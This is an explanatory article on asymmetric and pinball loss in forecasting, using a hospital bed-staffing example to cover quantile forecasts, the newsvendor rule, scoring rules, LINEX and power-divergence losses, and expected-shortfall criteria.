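# Asymmetric and pinball loss in tail-risk forecasting, and the uncertainty a forecaster should report

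## What are asymmetric loss and pinball loss?

A loss function assigns a penalty to every combination of forecast and outcome. The loss is asymmetric when a forecast that is too low receives a different penalty from one that is too high by the same amount. Pinball loss is the standard asymmetric loss for forecasts of quantiles, such as the 90th percentile. Its penalty grows in proportion to the size of the error, at one rate for forecasts that are too low and another for forecasts that are too high.

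Many everyday losses are asymmetric in this way. *Loss Functions in Time Series Forecasting* (Lee, 2007) repeats several examples from the economist Clive Granger. Arriving at the airport ten minutes early has different consequences from arriving ten minutes late, and a lecture room with ten seats too many is a different problem from one with ten too few. Underestimating the peak water level behind a dam is usually a much worse mistake than overestimating it. In all these cases, a person who wants to keep losses low should move their plan away from the mean or median of what they expect, towards the less harmful mistake. The loss function determines how far.

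### Forecast distributions, point forecasts and quantiles

Suppose a hospital must decide how many beds to staff next week, during an influenza wave. The outcome is the number of patients who will need a bed. The forecaster has 25 scenarios, which they think are equally likely. The outcome is 60 patients in five scenarios, 90 in twelve, 120 in six, 150 in one and 300 in one. These figures are invented.

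The probabilities that a forecaster assigns to all possible values of the outcome make up the forecast distribution. A point forecast is a single number reported in place of that distribution. Statisticians generally prefer the distribution, but Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, concedes that many practical situations require one number, because of a decision, a reporting requirement or tradition. The hospital, for example, must choose a single number of beds to staff.

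The quantile at level τ (tau, a number between 0 and 1) is the value that the outcome falls at or below with probability τ. If no value in a short list of scenarios fits exactly, the convention is to take the smallest value for which this probability is at least τ. Here 17 of the 25 scenarios (68%) are at or below 90 patients and 23 (92%) are at or below 120, so the 0.9 quantile is 120. The median, which is the 0.5 quantile, is 90, and the mean is 102.

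### Expected loss, the mean and the median

A loss function need not be symmetric. Granger's conditions, as Lee lists them, require only that the loss is zero for a perfect forecast, is never negative, and never falls as the error grows in either direction.

Because the outcome is still unknown, the forecaster minimises the expected loss, which is the probability-weighted average of the losses under each possible outcome. The best point forecast is the number with the lowest expected loss. For a forecast x and an outcome y, this is the mean under squared error, (x − y)², and the median under absolute error, |x − y|. The hospital's 25 scenarios show both results, with pinball loss at level 0.9 for comparison.

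| Point forecast | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error | Expected pinball loss, level 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 (median) | 2,304 | 24.0 | 16.8 |
| 102 (mean) | 2,160 | 28.3 | 14.2 |
| 120 (0.9 quantile) | 2,484 | 34.8 | 10.2 |

Each column has its lowest entry in a different row, although the scenarios and their probabilities never change.

Squared error and absolute error both treat high and low misses alike. A forecast that is 30 beds too low has a squared error of 900 and an absolute error of 30, and so does a forecast that is 30 beds too high. In the table, the mean looks more cautious than the median because the one scenario with 300 patients pulls it up, not because squared error penalizes a shortage of beds more than a surplus. Squaring gives that scenario nearly three quarters of the expected squared error at the mean, and the scenario would pull the mean down just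 as strongly if it were equally far below the rest.

Most forecasters nevertheless use squared error. Gneiting surveyed the 2008 volumes of leading journals and found it in 58 of the 63 forecasting papers in *Monthly Weather Review* and 21 of the 32 in the *International Journal of Forecasting*. Lee, following Granger, attributes its popularity largely to mathematical convenience.

### The pinball loss

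For a point forecast x, an outcome y and a level τ, the pinball loss is

- τ × (y − x) if the outcome is at or above the forecast;
- (1 − τ) × (x − y) if the outcome is below the forecast.

In words, the forecaster pays τ for each unit of underprediction and 1 − τ for each unit of overprediction.

At level τ = 0.9, if the forecast is 120 beds and 150 patients arrive, the forecast is 30 too low and the loss is 0.9 × 30 = 27. If 90 arrive, the forecast is 30 too high and the loss is 0.1 × 30 = 3. The errors are the same size, but the loss is nine times as large when the forecast is too low. This factor is called the cost ratio, the loss per unit of underprediction divided by the loss per unit of overprediction, and it always equals τ/(1 − τ). Levels below 0.5 penalize overprediction more than underprediction. *Canopy Tree Height Estimation Using Quantile Regression* (2026), a paper on measuring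 forests by remote sensing, uses the example of τ = 0.2, where each unit of overprediction adds four times as much loss as a unit of underprediction.

With the forecast fixed at 120 and the outcome on the horizontal axis, the graph of the loss is a lopsided V. It touches zero at 120 and rises steeply to the right, by 0.9 per unit, and gently to the left, by 0.1 per unit. *Sequential Quantile Prediction of Time Series* (2009) describes the function as a tilted absolute value. At τ = 0.5 the tilt disappears, the loss is half the absolute error, and the best forecast is again the median. Economists also call the function "check", "tick" and "lil-lin", according to Lee.

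Both arms of the V are straight, so doubling a miss in the same direction doubles the loss. If 300 patients turn up and the hospital has staffed 120 beds, the loss from the shortfall of 180 is six times the loss from a shortfall of 30. Under squared error it would be 36 times as large. Pinball loss therefore treats over-forecasts and under-forecasts differently, but its penalty grows only in proportion to the size of the miss, which matters when very large misses do disproportionate harm.

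Expected pinball loss is lowest when the forecast is the quantile at level τ. Raising the forecast by one unit reduces the loss by τ if the outcome lies above it and increases the loss by 1 − τ otherwise. At that quantile, the expected decrease equals the expected increase.

Only the ratio of the two costs affects this choice. Gneiting notes that multiplying a loss function by a positive constant does not change the best point forecast. If each missing bed costs the hospital €900, for transferring a patient elsewhere, and each idle bed costs €100, the hospital's cost is 1,000 times the pinball loss at level 0.9, and the forecast stays at 120.

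Finding the two costs is harder than applying the formula. Cressie (2022) tried to do so for floods in *Decisions, decisions, decisions in an uncertain environment*. After rivers flooded towns in eastern Australia in early 2022, the head of the Insurance Council of Australia said that only about 3% of the money spent on such disasters goes to prevention and planning, and the other 97% to cleaning up. Cressie used this split to justify predicting a river's crest with the 0.97 quantile when officials must decide whether to evacuate. This is a rough calibration at best, because τ has to express the costs of predicting ten centimetres too low or ten centimetres too high, and shares of total spending don't measure those costs.

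### Beliefs, the reported number and its expected cost

Three parts of the hospital's problem are easy to confuse. The forecaster's beliefs are the 25 scenarios and their probabilities. The number of beds that suits the decision is 120. The expected cost of choosing 120 beds is 10.2 in pinball units, or €10,200 with the costs above.

If idle beds became as expensive as missing ones, the best number would drop from 120 to 90, even though the forecaster's beliefs about influenza had not changed. If both costs doubled, the best number would stay at 120 and the expected cost would double. So a reader who sees only "120" cannot tell whether the forecaster expects about 120 patients, or expects about 90 and is guarding against a shortage.

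Very different loss functions can lead to the same best number, so Cressie thinks the answer should include the minimised expected loss as well as the decision. He would also stop calling this expected loss "risk", the traditional term in decision theory, because most people take that word to mean a probability.

### Scores for forecasts

A loss function can also be used to score a forecast once the outcome is known, so forecasters need to know in advance how they will be scored. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) gives two ways to tell them, either specifying the loss function or naming the summary of the forecast distribution they should report. Gneiting showed what can go wrong otherwise by simulating a highly volatile asset price over 100,000 days. One forecaster knew the process that generated the prices and reported the true mean every day, while another always answered 0.05. The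 informed forecaster had the lower average squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the higher average absolute error, 0.97 against 0.96, because the median, not the mean, minimizes expected absolute error. Had she reported the median instead, her average absolute error would have been 0.86.

The remedy is a consistent scoring function, which gives a point forecast the best expected score when it equals the requested summary of the distribution. Squared error is consistent for the mean, absolute error for the median, and pinball loss at level τ for the τ-quantile.

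A proper scoring rule does the same for whole distributions, because forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Under such a rule, a forecaster who believes the 300-patient scenario has a 1 in 25 chance cannot expect to gain by leaving it out.

Calibration is the agreement between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is calibrated, the outcome falls at or below the 0.9 quantile about 90% of the time over many weeks. A forecaster who issues the same very wide distribution every week can be calibrated and still be of little use. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004) therefore describes the aim as issuing the sharpest, or most concentrated, distributions that calibration allows.

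Two proper scoring rules dominate the literature on forecast distributions. Gneiting and Raftery write them as rewards, while Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025) write them as losses in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, so lower is better. The loss convention is more convenient alongside pinball loss, where lower is also better.

The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast assigned to the outcome. If the forecast is a list of scenarios, the score uses probabilities instead of densities. The hospital's forecaster gave 90 patients a probability of 12 in 25, so the score is 0.73 if 90 arrive. Outcomes of 150 and 300 patients each had a probability of 1 in 25, so the score for either is 3.22. The score does not depend on how far the outcome lay from the bulk of the forecast.

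The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) takes distance into account. For every possible threshold, it takes the forecast probability that the outcome falls at or below that threshold, subtracts 1 if it did or 0 if it did not, and squares the difference. It then adds up the squares across all thresholds. The result equals twice the pinball loss averaged over all quantile levels. It has the same unit as the outcome, here patients, and for a point forecast it equals the absolute error.

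### Origins

In *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function*, first published in 1969, Granger (2001) objected that prediction theory considered only squared error, although costs in economics and management are often asymmetric. He suggested keeping the usual predictor and adding a constant to it. For the hospital, that would mean adding 18 to the mean of 102. Granger called the method useful but suboptimal. The right amount to add depends on how spread out the forecast distribution is, which may vary from week to week. For losses that rise in a straight line on each side, as in pinball loss, he found a simple expression for the constant.

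The quantile of a sample could already be found by solving a simple minimisation problem. *Regression Quantiles* (Bassett and Koenker, 1978) extended that problem to linear regression, which fits an outcome as a linear function of other variables. A hospital could use this method to estimate, say, the 0.9 quantile of next week's demand from this week's admissions. *Quantile Regression* (Koenker and Hallock, 2001) illustrates the method with examples including chief executives' pay, food expenditure and infant birthweight.

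The loss function is older than quantile regression. Gneiting traces the result that the optimal forecast under this loss is a quantile back to textbooks by Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and Ferguson (1967), and *The Earth Mover's Pinball Loss* (2021) also cites a 1964 paper by Fox and Rubin. Kolassa's *Minitutorial* (2023) credits the 1978 paper with popularising the loss.

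## Which single number should be forecast when one error costs more than the other?

The best number to forecast is a quantile, as with pinball loss. Its level is c_u/(c_u + c_o), where c_u is the cost of each unit by which the forecast is too low and c_o is the cost of each unit by which it is too high. At the hospital's cost ratio of nine to one, the level is 0.9.

### Deriving the rule

Write F(x) for the probability that the outcome falls at or below x, and suppose that the outcome varies on a continuous scale. The expected cost of forecasting x is

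c_u × (average shortfall) + c_o × (average surplus).

For a forecast x and an outcome y, the shortfall is y − x when y is above x, and the surplus is x − y when y is below x. Each is zero otherwise.

Now raise x slightly. The shortfall shrinks only in cases where the outcome lies above x, so its average falls at the rate 1 − F(x). The surplus grows in all the other cases, so its average rises at the rate F(x). The derivative of the expected cost is therefore

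c_o × F(x) − c_u × (1 − F(x)).

Setting the derivative of the expected cost to zero gives F(x) = c_u/(c_u + c_o). The derivative is negative below that point and positive above it, so the point is a minimum. Dividing both costs by their sum turns the cost function into the pinball loss with τ = c_u/(c_u + c_o). The derivation does not assume any particular shape for the distribution.

### The hospital with normally distributed demand

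Suppose the hospital's forecaster replaces the 25 scenarios with a normal distribution (a bell curve) for next week's demand, with mean 100 and standard deviation 20. The 0.9 quantile of any normal distribution is about 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so the hospital should staff 100 + 1.28 × 20, or about 125.6 beds, which rounds up to 126.

In units of the cost of one idle bed, c_o = 1 and c_u = 9. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected cost at the best number is (c_u + c_o) × σ × φ(z), where z is how many standard deviations that number lies above the mean and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z. With σ = 20, this is 10 × 20 × 0.1755, or about 35. At the mean, where z = 0, the same formula gives 10 × 20 × 0.3989, or about 80.

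With 100 beds, the hospital has an average shortage of 8 beds and an average surplus of 8, counting weeks without a shortage or a surplus as zero. With 125.6 beds, the average shortage drops below 1 and the average surplus rises to nearly 27. The extra beds leave 19 more idle on average and prevent a shortage of 7, which is worthwhile if a missing bed is nine times as bad as an idle one.

The forecaster still expects 100 patients. A manager who mistakes 126 for the expected demand and adds a reserve counts the cost of a shortage twice.

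### The newsvendor problem

Operations researchers call this decision the newsvendor problem. A vendor orders papers before knowing the day's demand, and unsold copies are worthless by night. The problem seems to go back to 1888, when the economist Francis Edgeworth worked out how much cash a bank should hold against random withdrawals.

Olivares, Terwiesch and Cassorla (2008), in *Structural Estimation of the Newsvendor Model*, use the field's terms "underage" for the cost of ordering too little and "overage" for the cost of ordering too much. The optimal order, known as the "critical fractile" solution, is the quantile derived above.

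For a vendor, the costs of the two errors follow from prices. If a paper costs €1 and sells for €3, each missed sale loses €2 of profit and each unsold copy loses €1. The quantile level is therefore 2/3, so the vendor should order enough to meet demand on two days out of three. If the selling price drops to €1.25, a missed sale loses only €0.25 and the level falls to 0.2. With a margin this thin, the vendor should expect to sell out on four days out of five.

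The rule applies when the decision-maker can choose any quantity. When they can only choose whether to act, the same kind of cost comparison gives a probability threshold for acting instead.

### Changing the cost ratio, and stating it

The table shows the hospital's best number for several cost ratios, with the cost of an idle bed held at 1.

| Cost ratio | Quantile level | Best number of beds | Expected cost there | Expected cost at 100 beds |
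|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 100.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 116.8 | 28.0 | 39.9 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 125.6 | 35.1 | 79.8 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 132.9 | 41.3 | 159.6 |

Raising the ratio from 4 to 9 adds about nine beds to the forecast, and raising it from 9 to 19 adds about seven more. The steps are small because a bell curve has thin tails. With the earlier 25 scenarios, the best forecast is 120 beds at ratios of 4 and 9 and 150 at a ratio of 19. Above a ratio of 24, the best forecast jumps to 300 beds, the number needed in the single worst scenario.

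To state its ratio, the hospital needs to know what one more missing bed and one more idle bed would each cost, which may differ a lot from the average costs. If the hospital has already paid a nurse for the week, cancelling the shift saves nothing. Often only one of the two costs appears in the accounts. In the operating rooms that Olivares and colleagues studied, reserving too much time left an expensive room idle, while reserving too little led to overruns, long hours for staff and worse service. *Mincer-Zarnovitz Quantile and Expectile Regressions for Forecast Evaluations under Aysmmetric Loss Functions* (Guler, Ng and Xiao, 2014) describes a manufacturer with a similar problem. Surplus stock raises insurance costs and ties up capital, both of which a firm can price, but unfilled orders lose it goodwill and future sales.

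Managers may find it easier to say how often they would tolerate a shortage. A shortage in one week out of 20 corresponds to a quantile level of 0.95 and a cost ratio of 19. A manager who insists on 99% is treating one missing bed as equivalent to 99 idle ones.

A rough ratio is often good enough. If the true ratio is 9 but the hospital plans for 4, it staffs 116.8 beds and its expected cost rises 12%, from 35.1 to 39.2. If it plans for 19, the cost rises 6%, to 37.1. Ignoring the asymmetry and staffing for the mean raises the cost by 127%. These figures are specific to the normal distribution. In the 25 scenarios, using the wrong ratio raises the cost much more when ratios are high.

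### Other losses that lead to the same quantile

Costs rarely rise in exact proportion to the error, but the quantile remains the best forecast for a wider class of losses. Gneiting (2011), in *Quantiles as optimal point forecasts*, calls them generalized piecewise linear. Take any function g that never decreases, and charge

- τ × (g(y) − g(x)) if the outcome y is at or above the forecast x;
- (1 − τ) × (g(x) − g(y)) if the outcome is below the forecast.

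The best forecast under pinball loss stays the same if the forecast and the outcome are both transformed by an increasing function g before the loss is computed, because g keeps outcomes in the same order. For example, the 0.9 quantile of the transformed outcome is g applied to the 0.9 quantile of the original outcome.

With g(x) = x, the loss is the ordinary pinball loss. For positive outcomes, the class also includes powers and the logarithm. With the logarithm, the loss depends only on the ratio of beds to patients, so staffing 50 beds for 100 patients is as bad as staffing 100 for 200. With g(x) = x², a shortage of a given size produces a larger loss when demand is high. The same number of beds minimizes the expected loss in each case, although the size of that loss differs.

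Generalized piecewise linear losses are the only ones that make the τ-quantile the best forecast for every distribution on a bounded range. Gneiting presents this theorem in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* and credits it to Thomson (1979) and Saerens (2000). It assumes that the loss is zero for a perfect forecast, never negative, continuous in the forecast, and smooth except where the forecast equals the outcome.

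Squared error with unequal weights is outside the class, and its best forecast is the expectile, which generalizes the mean as quantiles generalize the median. If the hospital's costs rise with the square of the error, still weighted nine to one, the best number is about 117 beds instead of 126. Squaring raises the cost of both big shortages and big surpluses, and big surpluses are far more common at 126 beds.

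Absolute percentage error, the size of the miss divided by the outcome, is also outside the class. Dividing by the outcome gives low outcomes extra weight, and Gneiting warns that using this measure encourages severe underforecasts. He cites three surveys of businesses and organizations, published between 1995 and 2007, in which 44% to 52% of respondents used it. Many of them may have adopted an asymmetric loss without meaning to.

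### Inferring the cost ratio from past forecasts

The rule also works in reverse. If a calibrated forecaster always reports the τ-quantile, the share of outcomes at or below the forecast estimates τ. If the hospital had enough beds in 45 of the last 50 weeks, the share is 0.9, which implies a cost ratio of 9. With only 50 weeks of data, though, one standard error either side of 0.9 covers ratios from about 6 to 16.

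Olivares and colleagues use this calculation only as a preliminary step. It provides no statistical test, assumes that the cost ratio never changes, and does not account for differences in how predictable cases are, which the planner may know about. Their fuller method first estimates the distribution of each operation's length from the characteristics of the case. It then finds which quantile of that distribution matches the reserved time, converts the quantile level into a cost ratio, and relates the ratios to features of the case. Applied to cardiac surgery, the method indicated that the hospital gave more weight to idle operating rooms than to overruns and long hours.

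Guler and colleagues instead fit quantile regressions of the outcome on the forecast at a range of levels, and look for a level at which the fitted line is consistent with outcome = forecast. For the manufacturer of electronic components, the typical level was 0.8, so the firm seemed to treat underforecasts as four times as costly as overforecasts.

That figure may be biased because the outcome was measured by shipments rather than demand, and a firm can ship only what it has. If production followed the forecasts, shipments would seldom exceed them, whatever the firm thought about costs. Guler and colleagues also dropped records with zero shipments, even where the forecast was positive. If those zeros were real, leaving them out biased the estimate in the opposite direction.

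### Rational caution or plain bias?

A forecaster whose errors fall mostly on one side may be guarding against the costlier mistake, or may be wrong about the distribution. Suppose one hospital planner believes the true distribution of demand and applies a cost ratio of 9, while another treats both errors as equally costly but wrongly thinks average demand is 125.6. They staff the same number of beds, so their records are identical.

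Overconfidence can also distort the inferred ratio. A planner who applies a ratio of 9 but thinks the standard deviation is 10 when it is really 20 would staff 112.8 beds. That is enough in 74% of weeks, so an outside analyst would infer a ratio of 2.8. After adding outside evidence on forecasting biases and costs, Olivares and colleagues concluded that overconfidence and conflicting incentives were important causes of the overruns.

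So the inference assumes that forecasters know the right distribution, minimize their expected loss, and have a loss of the type the analyst has chosen. *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2005) showed how to estimate the asymmetry without seeing the forecaster's model. An analyst can test some of these assumptions using information available at the time of the forecast. The same cost ratio should explain the errors after high and low forecasts, and in volatile and calm periods. If the hospital runs short in 25% of the weeks that follow a shortage but 3% of other weeks, no constant ratio will fit. A planner guarding against shortages should also add more beds when demand is harder to predict, whereas someone with a fixed bias would add the same number every week.

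In *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005) tested the rationality of 108 participants in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, using squared error with unequal weights. Ninety of the 108 had underpredicted growth in nominal output on average. The tests rejected the joint hypothesis of rationality and symmetric loss at the 5% level for between 19 and 56 forecasters, depending on which background information they used. When the tests allowed asymmetry, most versions rejected rationality about as often as would be expected by chance. The asymmetry needed was modest, with most estimates of the asymmetry parameter between 0.3 and 0.5. At 0.4, the loss from overpredicting growth is one and a half times the loss from underpredicting it by the same amount.

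This weakens the case that the forecasters were irrational without showing that they were rational. Some contributed only 20 forecasts, and Elliott and colleagues acknowledge their tests have little power in samples that small. They also show that inefficient use of information and asymmetric loss can cancel out, so an irrational forecaster can pass a conventional test.

Inferred ratios can disagree even about which error is worse, as they do for the US Federal Reserve staff's Greenbook forecasts of economic growth. Guler and colleagues found that quantile levels from 0.30 to 0.45 fitted the forecasts for 1969 to 2000, so the Fed appeared to treat overprediction as roughly 1.5 times as bad as underprediction. They suggest this is because predicting too much growth in a slump could signal a false recovery and lead to overly tight monetary policy. But *Interpretation of point forecasts with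 unknown directive* (Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting, 2015) estimated a level of 0.59, with a standard error of 0.04, for forecasts issued late in the preceding quarter over 1969 to 2012. That level makes underprediction about 1.4 times as bad as overprediction.

For forecasts issued nearer the middle of the quarter, Schmidt and colleagues found that no constant level fitted well. In their preferred model, the level rises from 0.46 when the Fed predicted no growth to 0.63 when it predicted 4%. Guler and colleagues report that Patton and Timmermann had earlier estimated the loss from overprediction at 3.5 times the loss from underprediction when growth was weak, but only 1.3 times when it was strong. A changing ratio might explain part of the disagreement, though the different samples and forecast dates may matter too.

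Schmidt and colleagues also object to trying to recover a loss function from forecasts at all. Every generalized piecewise linear loss at level τ produces the same forecasts, so a forecast record can reveal at most the quantile level, and only if we assume that the forecaster reports quantiles. When the forecast distributions are normal, a forecast a quarter of a standard deviation below the mean is both the 0.40 quantile and the 0.35 expectile. Reading it as a quantile implies a loss that weights overprediction 1.5 times as heavily as underprediction, while reading it as an expectile implies a ratio of 1.9, applied to squared errors.

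They found a similar bias in a European weather model's rainfall forecasts for London, which were too high when the model predicted extreme amounts. Experts tune such models by hand, so the bias could reflect their preferences, but it could equally be an unintended modelling error. Elliott and colleagues conclude that economists need data on the costs of forecast errors of different signs and sizes.

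## What attitude to risk does each loss function express?

A hospital may want spare beds because a missing bed is worse than an idle one, or because its managers are especially afraid of very large shortages. Pinball loss can penalize each missing bed more than each idle one, but it can't represent the extra fear of large shortages, because doubling a shortage always doubles the loss.

Suppose the hospital had to choose between a certain shortage of 10 beds and a coin toss between no shortage and a shortage of 20. At level 0.9, the pinball loss is 9 for the certain shortage and averages 9 for the coin toss. A planner who minimises expected pinball loss is therefore risk-neutral, meaning indifferent between the two options. A risk-averse planner would take the certain shortage. So would a planner who minimises expected squared error, which is 100 for the certain shortage and 200 for the coin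 toss. But squared error, unlike pinball loss at this level, penalises a surplus of 20 beds as heavily as a shortage of 20.

Several loss functions penalise errors in one direction more than the other and also give extra weight to large errors. A hospital might want that extra weight because harm grows faster than the shortage, for example if neighbouring hospitals can take 10 extra patients but not 100. Or the harm may be proportional to the shortage, but the managers are risk-averse. The same formula can describe both situations, so the hospital's choices alone are not enough to tell which one applies.

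### Squared error with unequal weights

The simplest such loss squares the error and keeps the weights of pinball loss:

- τ × (y − x)² if the outcome y is at or above the forecast x;
- (1 − τ) × (x − y)² if the outcome is below the forecast.

The best forecast is the expectile at level τ. Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives τ × (average shortage) = (1 − τ) × (average surplus), so at level 0.9 the average surplus must be nine times the average shortage. At the roughly 117 beds already found for normal demand, the average surplus is 19.4 beds and the average shortage is 2.15. At the 0.9 quantile, by contrast, a surplus is nine times as likely as a shortage, whatever their sizes.

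An expectile depends on how large the errors are, so extreme scenarios can change it a lot. In the 25 scenarios, the 0.9 expectile is 150 beds and the 0.9 quantile is 120, because the expectile reflects how far 300 patients would exceed the hospital's capacity. With the bell curve, the expectile was lower than the quantile.

### LINEX loss

The economist Hal Varian introduced LINEX loss in the 1970s for assessing property values. The name is short for "linear-exponential". For an outcome y and a forecast x, the loss is

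b × (exp(a(y − x)) − a(y − x) − 1).

The constant b only sets the scale. If a is positive, the loss grows exponentially when the forecast is too low and almost linearly when it is too high. A negative a reverses this.

LINEX penalizes a shortage more heavily than an equal surplus, and the ratio grows with the size of the error. With a = 0.1282, a value chosen below to suit the hospital, it penalizes a shortage of 10 beds 2.4 times as heavily as a surplus of 10. The ratio is about 15 for 30 beds and over 300 for 60. For a single bed it is only 1.1, because LINEX is close to ordinary squared error when errors are small.

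To find the best forecast, write μ for the mean of the outcome. The expected loss is

b × (exp(−ax) × E[exp(ay)] − a(μ − x) − 1),

where E stands for the expected value. Its derivative with respect to x is

b × a × (1 − exp(−ax) × E[exp(ay)]).

The derivative is zero when exp(ax) = E[exp(ay)], so the best forecast is x = (1/a) × ln E[exp(ay)]. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, E[exp(ay)] equals exp(aμ + a²σ²/2). Taking the logarithm and dividing by a gives

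x = μ + (a/2) × σ².

Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, compare the optimal forecast under LINEX loss with the one under pinball loss, which is μ + zσ, where z is about 1.28 at level 0.9. The safety margin grows with the variance under LINEX and with the standard deviation under pinball loss.

For the hospital, with a = 0.1282 and a standard deviation of 20, the LINEX forecast is 125.6 beds, the same as the 0.9 quantile. If the standard deviation doubles to 40, the 0.9 quantile rises to about 151 beds and the LINEX forecast to about 203, because the quantile's margin above the mean doubles while the LINEX margin quadruples.

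Units help explain the difference. The level τ is a pure number, so it doesn't define how many beds make a large shortage. If every possible demand moves twice as far from the mean, the best margin doubles. The LINEX parameter a is a rate per bed, and it sets the size of shortage at which the loss begins to rise steeply. When the spread doubles, shortages exceed that size in many more weeks.

The exponential also makes the forecast depend on outcomes far out in the tail. The term exp(ay) rises with demand while the bell curve falls, and their product peaks at μ + aσ². This peak is at about 151 patients when the standard deviation is 20 and about 305 when it is 40. Under the normal distribution with a standard deviation of 40, demand would reach 305 about once in seven million weeks. Nobody has data on such weeks, so the forecast of 203 beds depends heavily on the assumed shape of the tail.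 If demand followed a lognormal distribution, which has a heavier tail, the expected loss would be infinite for every number of beds.

Cressie calibrated LINEX to the 0.97 quantile of a normal distribution and obtained a parameter of magnitude 3.76/σ, where σ is the spread of the forecast. A planner who recalibrates this way every week always gets the 0.97 quantile, and the loss function has no effect of its own on the margin. To express a stable dislike of large shortages, the planner has to keep the parameter fixed while σ changes.

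Adding the same number of beds every week is a poor substitute for either rule. Christoffersen and Diebold show that a constant margin, suited to average volatility, can do worse than no margin in calm periods. If the hospital always adds 25.6 beds, it does worse than adding none once the standard deviation falls below about 12 under LINEX, or about 6 under pinball loss.

### Power-divergence loss

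Demand for beds, river levels and house prices cannot be negative, and people often judge errors in such quantities by ratio. Pearse, Cressie and Gunawan (2024), in *Optimal prediction of positive-valued spatial processes*, study a family of losses designed for them. For a parameter λ other than 0 or −1, the loss is

[y × ((y/x)^λ − 1) + λ(x − y)] / (λ(λ + 1)).

The best forecast is (E[y^(λ+1)])^(1/(λ+1)), a generalised average called a power mean. It equals the ordinary mean in the limiting case λ = 0 and the root mean square at λ = 1. Raising λ raises the forecast unless the outcome is certain, so Pearse and colleagues describe λ as a dial for caution.

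Whether a loss function is symmetric depends on how one compares errors. If 100 patients arrive, 50 beds is too few by a factor of two and 200 is too many by the same factor. Squared error, which statisticians usually call symmetric, penalizes the surplus four times as much as the shortage. Power-divergence loss penalizes the two errors equally at λ = 1 and penalizes the shortage more when λ is above 1.

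When λ and the relative spread are small, the best forecast is roughly the mean multiplied by 1 + λ × CV²/2, where CV is the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). If the mean stays the same, the margin above it grows roughly in proportion to the variance, as it does under LINEX. If the mean and standard deviation both double, as they might when two identical hospitals face the same wave, the margin only doubles.

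### The losses compared

The table compares the best number of beds under each loss, with each loss's parameters set so that the best number is 125.6 when the standard deviation is 20. Squared error needs weights of 28 to 1 to reach that number. In the first two columns, the power-divergence row uses a lognormal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, because a normal distribution allows negative demand.

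| Loss function | Standard deviation 20 | Standard deviation 40 | The 25 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinball, level 0.9 | 125.6 | 151 | 120 |
| Squared error, weights 28 to 1 | 125.6 | 151 | 205 |
| LINEX, a = 0.1282 | 125.6 | 203 | 275 |
| Power-divergence, λ = 11.64 | 125.6 | 237 | 233 |

The first column alone does not distinguish these attitudes. Doubling the spread separates LINEX and power-divergence loss from the other two, but weighted squared error still gives the same result as pinball loss. Neither of these has a built-in scale, so the margin for both is a fixed number of standard deviations as long as the distribution keeps its shape.

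The four loss functions give different forecasts for the 25 scenarios. The 0.9 quantile would stay at 120 if the worst scenario had 3,000 patients instead of 300. The LINEX forecast depends almost entirely on that scenario, but halving its probability to 1 in 50 would lower the forecast by only about five beds. A forecaster who is unsure whether the worst case has a probability of 1 in 25 or 1 in 50 can therefore still give a fairly stable LINEX forecast, but must be confident about how many patients the worst case would involve.

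### Minimising the average cost or the worst costs

A planner can also express risk aversion by keeping the original cost function but minimising something other than the average cost. The hospital's cost is still 9 per missing bed and 1 per idle bed, but the planner might minimise a high percentile of it, as some lockdown models do, or the average cost in the worst weeks.

That last quantity is the expected shortfall of the cost. The expected shortfall at level τ is the average outcome in the worst share 1 − τ of cases. Operations researchers usually call it conditional value-at-risk. For demand in the 25 scenarios, the worst 10% of cases is two and a half scenarios: the one with 300 patients, the one with 150 and half of one with 120. Their average is 204, while the 0.9 quantile is 120. Expected shortfall reflects how bad the tail is, but forecasts of it are harder to check than forecasts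 of a quantile.

Besbes and Rieger (2026), in *Beyond Expected Profit*, give the formula in a form that is convenient for optimisation. For a cost C, the expected shortfall is the lowest value, over all thresholds t, of

t + E[max(C − t, 0)] / (1 − τ).

The τ-quantile of C is one of the thresholds that achieve this minimum. Rearranging the formula shows that expected shortfall equals the mean plus 1/(1 − τ) times the lowest expected pinball loss. For demand in the 25 scenarios, that is 102 + 10.2/0.1, which is again 204.

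When the planner minimises the expected shortfall of the cost at level β, the best number of beds is a weighted average of two quantiles of demand. Liu and Zhu (2022), in *Newsvendor Conditional Value-at-Risk Minimisation*, credit the formula to Gotoh and Takano (2007). With a cost ratio of nine and β = 0.9, the formula gives 0.1 × (0.09 quantile) + 0.9 × (0.99 quantile). The low quantile appears because a very quiet week, with many idle beds, can also be among the costliest.

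The next table applies three criteria to the hospital. The cost columns refer to normal demand with a standard deviation of 20.

| Planner minimises | Beds, normal demand | Beds, 25 scenarios | Expected cost | 0.9 quantile of cost | Expected shortfall of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 125.6 | 120 | 35.1 | 59.3 | 103.9 |
| 0.9 quantile of cost | 126.3 | 114 | 35.1 | 59.2 | 101.0 |
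| Expected shortfall of cost | 139.2 | 276 | 41.1 | 66.0 | 80.5 |

With normal demand, minimising the expected shortfall adds nearly 14 beds. The average cost rises by 17%, and the average cost over the worst tenth of weeks falls by 23%.

Minimising the 0.9 quantile of cost barely changes the plan under normal demand, but in the 25 scenarios it reduces the number of beds to 114. The scenarios with 150 and 300 patients have a combined probability of only 8%, so the planner can ignore them and choose the number of beds that best suits the rest. The hospital is then less prepared for the worst case than if the planner had minimised average cost, even though a high percentile sounds like a cautious criterion.

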